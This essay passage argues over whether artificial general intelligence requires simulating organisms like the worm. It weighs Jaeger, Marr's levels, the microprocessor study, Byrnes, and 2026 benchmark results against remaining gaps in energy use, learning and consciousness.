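Jaeger's claim about ambiguity is a prediction about what machines can do, and his own example of a bacterium partly counts against it. Natural selection, rather than the bacterium itself, determined what was relevant by favouring bacteria that swam towards food over many generations. Training also adjusts an AI system over many trials until it responds to what matters for the task. Jaeger would answer that a person chose the measure of success. The goals do come from different places, but that doesn't show that the trained system will be worse at picking out what is relevant.

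Jaeger's argument also doesn't support using the worm as a benchmark. A simulated worm would be an algorithm too, so by his standard it would not be an agent, however faithful it was. He accepts that computers can imitate self-manufacture but thinks the imitation would always be incomplete. The simulated bacterium from Illinois, for example, grows and divides but doesn't make the graphics cards it runs on. If Jaeger is right, finishing the worm simulation would bring AGI no closer. A faithful emulation of a worm would, however, count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system, assuming they class its nervous system as one.

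### Birds and aircraft

The usual reply to such arguments is that aircraft fly without flapping. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics, and that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that could pass for pigeons. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making the same point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

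*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. They helped to develop simple models of how wings produce lift, tested them in a wind tunnel and built gliders based on the results. An aeroplane therefore owes more to birds than a blimp does. But the Wrights used wings without copying feathers or flapping, and they didn't have to reproduce a whole bird first.

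In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo suspected that flight had depended mainly on how much power an engine produced for its weight. Historical data showed that engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo suggests that the size of an artificial network and the length of its training may play the same role in AI. If so, developers would need only a few more years of work once the network's size matched a human brain and its training matched a human lifetime.

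As he says, this is weak evidence. Flight is a single case, and he may have chosen it because it fits. He also did not define "size" or "training time", and estimates of the brain's computation vary so widely that almost any date could count as the date of parity.

Kokotajlo also argues that evolution would have made the brain intricate even if a simpler design worked just as well. This is his reply to people who, as often happens, list things that the brain has and AI lacks and conclude that AI is far off. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth harder, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would have more chances to be eaten. Evolution therefore favours clever ways to save space, energy and time that an engineer with a large power supply might not need.

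Suppose brains had a 95% chance of being intricate if a simple design would suffice for AI, and a 100% chance if it wouldn't. Someone who began with even odds should then lower the probability of a simple design only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

The brain's intricacy therefore tells us almost nothing about which is true.

Kokotajlo says that to make a better argument, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that powerful AI probably requires it, and show that developers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks. The argument from the worm lacks even the first step. Nobody has simulated the worm, but that is a fact about biologists and their instruments, and a sceptic would have to say which ability the missing knowledge provides.

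### Adding 27 and 15

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the comparison with birds a theoretical basis. In *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he wrote that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because aerodynamics explains what feathers are for. He thought scientists should describe a system like the brain at three levels. As *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* explains, the computational level covers the task, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, and the implementational level covers the physical parts.

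A pocket calculator adding 27 and 15 shows the difference. The task is to find the sum, 42. Suppose the calculator works in decimal digits. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, keeps the 2 and carries the 1, then adds 2, 1 and 1 to get 4. A laptop works in binary instead:

011011 + 001111 = 101010

This also gives 42. The task is the same, but the algorithm differs. Either algorithm could in principle be carried out by transistors, gears or a person with a pencil.

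Now suppose someone wants to emulate the calculator's chip transistor by transistor. Say it has 3,500 transistors, runs at 200,000 ticks a second, and takes a twentieth of a second to add two numbers and display the result. That is 10,000 ticks, so the emulation needs

3,500 × 10,000 = 35 million transistor updates

to reach 42. The laptop can add the two numbers directly with one instruction.

An emulation of a calculator can reproduce details that a program for doing arithmetic leaves out. On many eight-digit calculators, 1 ÷ 3 gives 0.3333333, and multiplying that by 3 gives 0.9999999. A program that does the arithmetic exactly gives 1. Predicting what this particular calculator will display, or how it will fail when a transistor burns out, requires knowing something about how it works. Similarly, an emulation could be the only way to preserve one person's memories and habits, even if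 it is a wasteful way to get a machine that can reason.

If the wiring diagram of a chip that adds were lost, nobody could emulate the chip, but people could still build a machine that adds. The comparison with intelligence is weakest in one respect, which is that mathematicians know exactly what addition is, but nobody has written down what intelligence is. Developers get around this problem by training networks on examples instead of writing the rule down.

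Marr's levels also may not separate cleanly in the brain. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, called them "nearly independent" and wrote that the problem determines the computation while the available hardware determines the mechanisms. Jaeger would say that the levels are too entangled to separate in living things. He may be right about cells, but an engineer only has to separate the task from how a brain does it.

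### Explaining, copying and matching

Scientists may fail to explain a machine even when they can copy it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used neuroscience methods to study the processor from an old Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors, and used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that reproduces the voltage on every wire. The simulation could start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

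Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that one game needs when it starts and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

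Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although none of them directly helped set that brightness. The chip had rhythms resembling brain waves, but they were by-products of its computation. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods would not give neuroscientists a satisfying understanding of the chip, even with unlimited data.

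The researchers therefore had an emulation of the chip but no explanation of how it works, at least from the methods they were testing. Reproducing what the chip does is a separate task from both. Their simulation was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time, but a programmer who has never seen the chip could write a good copy of Space Invaders after watching someone play it.

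"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that a processor is not a brain. The processor simulation also had an advantage that no worm model has, because its builders knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs and so needed only the wiring diagram.

Steven Byrnes goes further in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. One of his examples is a circuit that Adrian Thompson developed in the 1990s by simulated evolution. It used just 37 logic gates, apparently too few for its task, and seemed to rely on stray electrical effects between components. It behaved differently even on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks, because evolution uses whatever works.

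Another example comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where about 30 neurons control a rhythmic movement. Biologists know how they are connected but, after decades of work, still can't fully explain how they produce the rhythm. A programmer who needs one can write

output(t) = sin(2π · f · t)

where f is the number of beats a second. The mechanism is very complicated, but the useful part of what it does is simple. Byrnes argues that this is true of useful functions in the brain generally, since each must help the animal in some way that a person could describe.

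He concludes that human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of a worm neuron could be an accident, or could help the animal in a situation that arises once every five generations, and biologists may never find out which. But we can list what human intelligence includes, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool.

One reader objected that Byrnes was using two standards, asking for every molecular detail of the worm but only the main algorithms of the human. The objection is fair, because a short program would also be enough for the worm if all anyone wanted was a rule for crawling towards food. Byrnes clarified that his contrast is between explaining a particular set of behaviours and explaining a nervous system's entire design. Read that way, the comparison with the worm is mostly no longer surprising, but it is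 still useful to know that AI developers need only part of what a human brain does, whereas the sceptics ask for the worm's whole design.

That part could still be very hard to reproduce. Byrnes admits that his optimism about AGI within a few decades was partly a gut feeling and that many neuroscientists who know far more than he does disagree.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

AI systems without any model of an organism have since done well on tests designed to be hard for them. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can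 no longer distinguish between the best systems.

This doesn't refute Jaeger, who expected algorithms to be good at intricate proofs. A better test of his view is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best AI system a score of 0.5% in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports a score of 62.7% for Astra.

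The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. This is the fair figure for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps during play. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness may therefore have come from handling a long record of play.

Jaeger could correctly reply that every game is still a small world, with a limited set of moves and a goal chosen by its designer. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. But working out an unstated goal by experiment is much closer to solving an ill-defined problem than solving a chess puzzle is. Jaeger's claim remains testable only if he names in advance a task that no algorithm will manage.

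These systems copy an organism in a loose sense, since developers train them largely on human writing, and Schons counts language models as brain simulations. Step 2 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument might be true if it required only this kind of copying, but it would then not lead to their conclusion, because collecting text doesn't require a model of the brain. The sceptic's argument depends on copying the brain's mechanism, and Astra got its scores without doing that.

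### What is still missing, and what a worm could measure

Sceptics still make good points about energy, learning, physical skill and consciousness. A simulated organism would be a useful measure of some of these but not others.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and large AI systems need far more. Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the minimum wage. That is 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Energy use therefore has more effect on where people can afford to use AI than on whether they can build it. Kokotajlo makes the same point about aircraft, which use energy less efficiently than birds.

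Organism simulations are no help here, because they are even more wasteful. Suppose each of the 14,012 GPUs in the Fudan simulation drew 300 watts. At two minutes of computing for each second of brain activity, one second would need

14,012 × 300 watts × 120 seconds ≈ 500 million joules

compared with 20 joules for a real brain, or about 25 million times as much. A more faithful simulation would probably need more energy still.

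*Data efficiency.* Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or 100,000 times as many. Kokotajlo sketches a good argument that a sceptic could build from this gap. Jobs such as running a company or designing new chips provide few examples to learn from. An AI that learned slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had acquired them. If larger networks don't close the gap and decades of research haven't closed it, the gap could hold AI back for a long time.

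He didn't accept this argument, because he hadn't checked its premises and thought some of them were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need the energy efficiency of birds. But the first argument is still much better than citing the worm, because it includes a specific ability and a reason AI would need it.

Scientists could use a simulated animal to measure progress on this problem, but only if it learned, which the best-known worm and fly models don't. If a faithful simulation of a box jellyfish learned to avoid obstacles within minutes, as the real animal does, it would show that scientists understood one biological way of learning quickly. They would still have to find out whether the same method works for learning chemistry.

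*Continual learning.* People learn throughout their lives. Developers usually fix an AI model's connection strengths before releasing it, and after that it relies mostly on text that it keeps or looks up. Further training on something new may cause it to lose some of its earlier abilities. This is a serious limitation for a machine meant to replace a worker who improves over the years. A simulation that kept learning for a worm's whole life without losing its older habits would be real progress in understanding how animals do this. AI developers might borrow the method or find another one.

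A robot that can repair a pipe in an unfamiliar house needs physical skills that no mathematics test measures. Simulating an animal with a body does measure some control of movement, but the virtual flies showed that a trained controller can easily make a body walk without the connectome. Someone interested in these skills should test them directly, as the embodied Turing test would. The simulated nervous system matters only for explaining how the animal performs them.

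If Jaeger is right that only a system that makes and maintains itself can have goals of its own, a simulated organism can't measure progress towards a machine that has them, because the simulation depends on people to keep it running. If he is wrong and a program could have such goals, there is no obvious reason it would have to resemble an organism.

Koch and Tononi used the worm to make a point about conscious machines, which the test scores of 2026 don't address. An AI system could solve every problem that a person can and feel nothing. A perfect simulation of a worm wouldn't settle the matter either, since nobody knows whether real worms are conscious. According to Tononi's own theory, consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure and not on its program, which implies that an ordinary computer simulating a brain would not be conscious, however accurate the simulation. Hameroff's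 quantum theory has the same implication. People who believe that running the right program is enough would expect a faithful simulation of a conscious brain to be conscious. The two sides could still disagree about whether a simulated animal felt anything, even if it behaved exactly like a living one.
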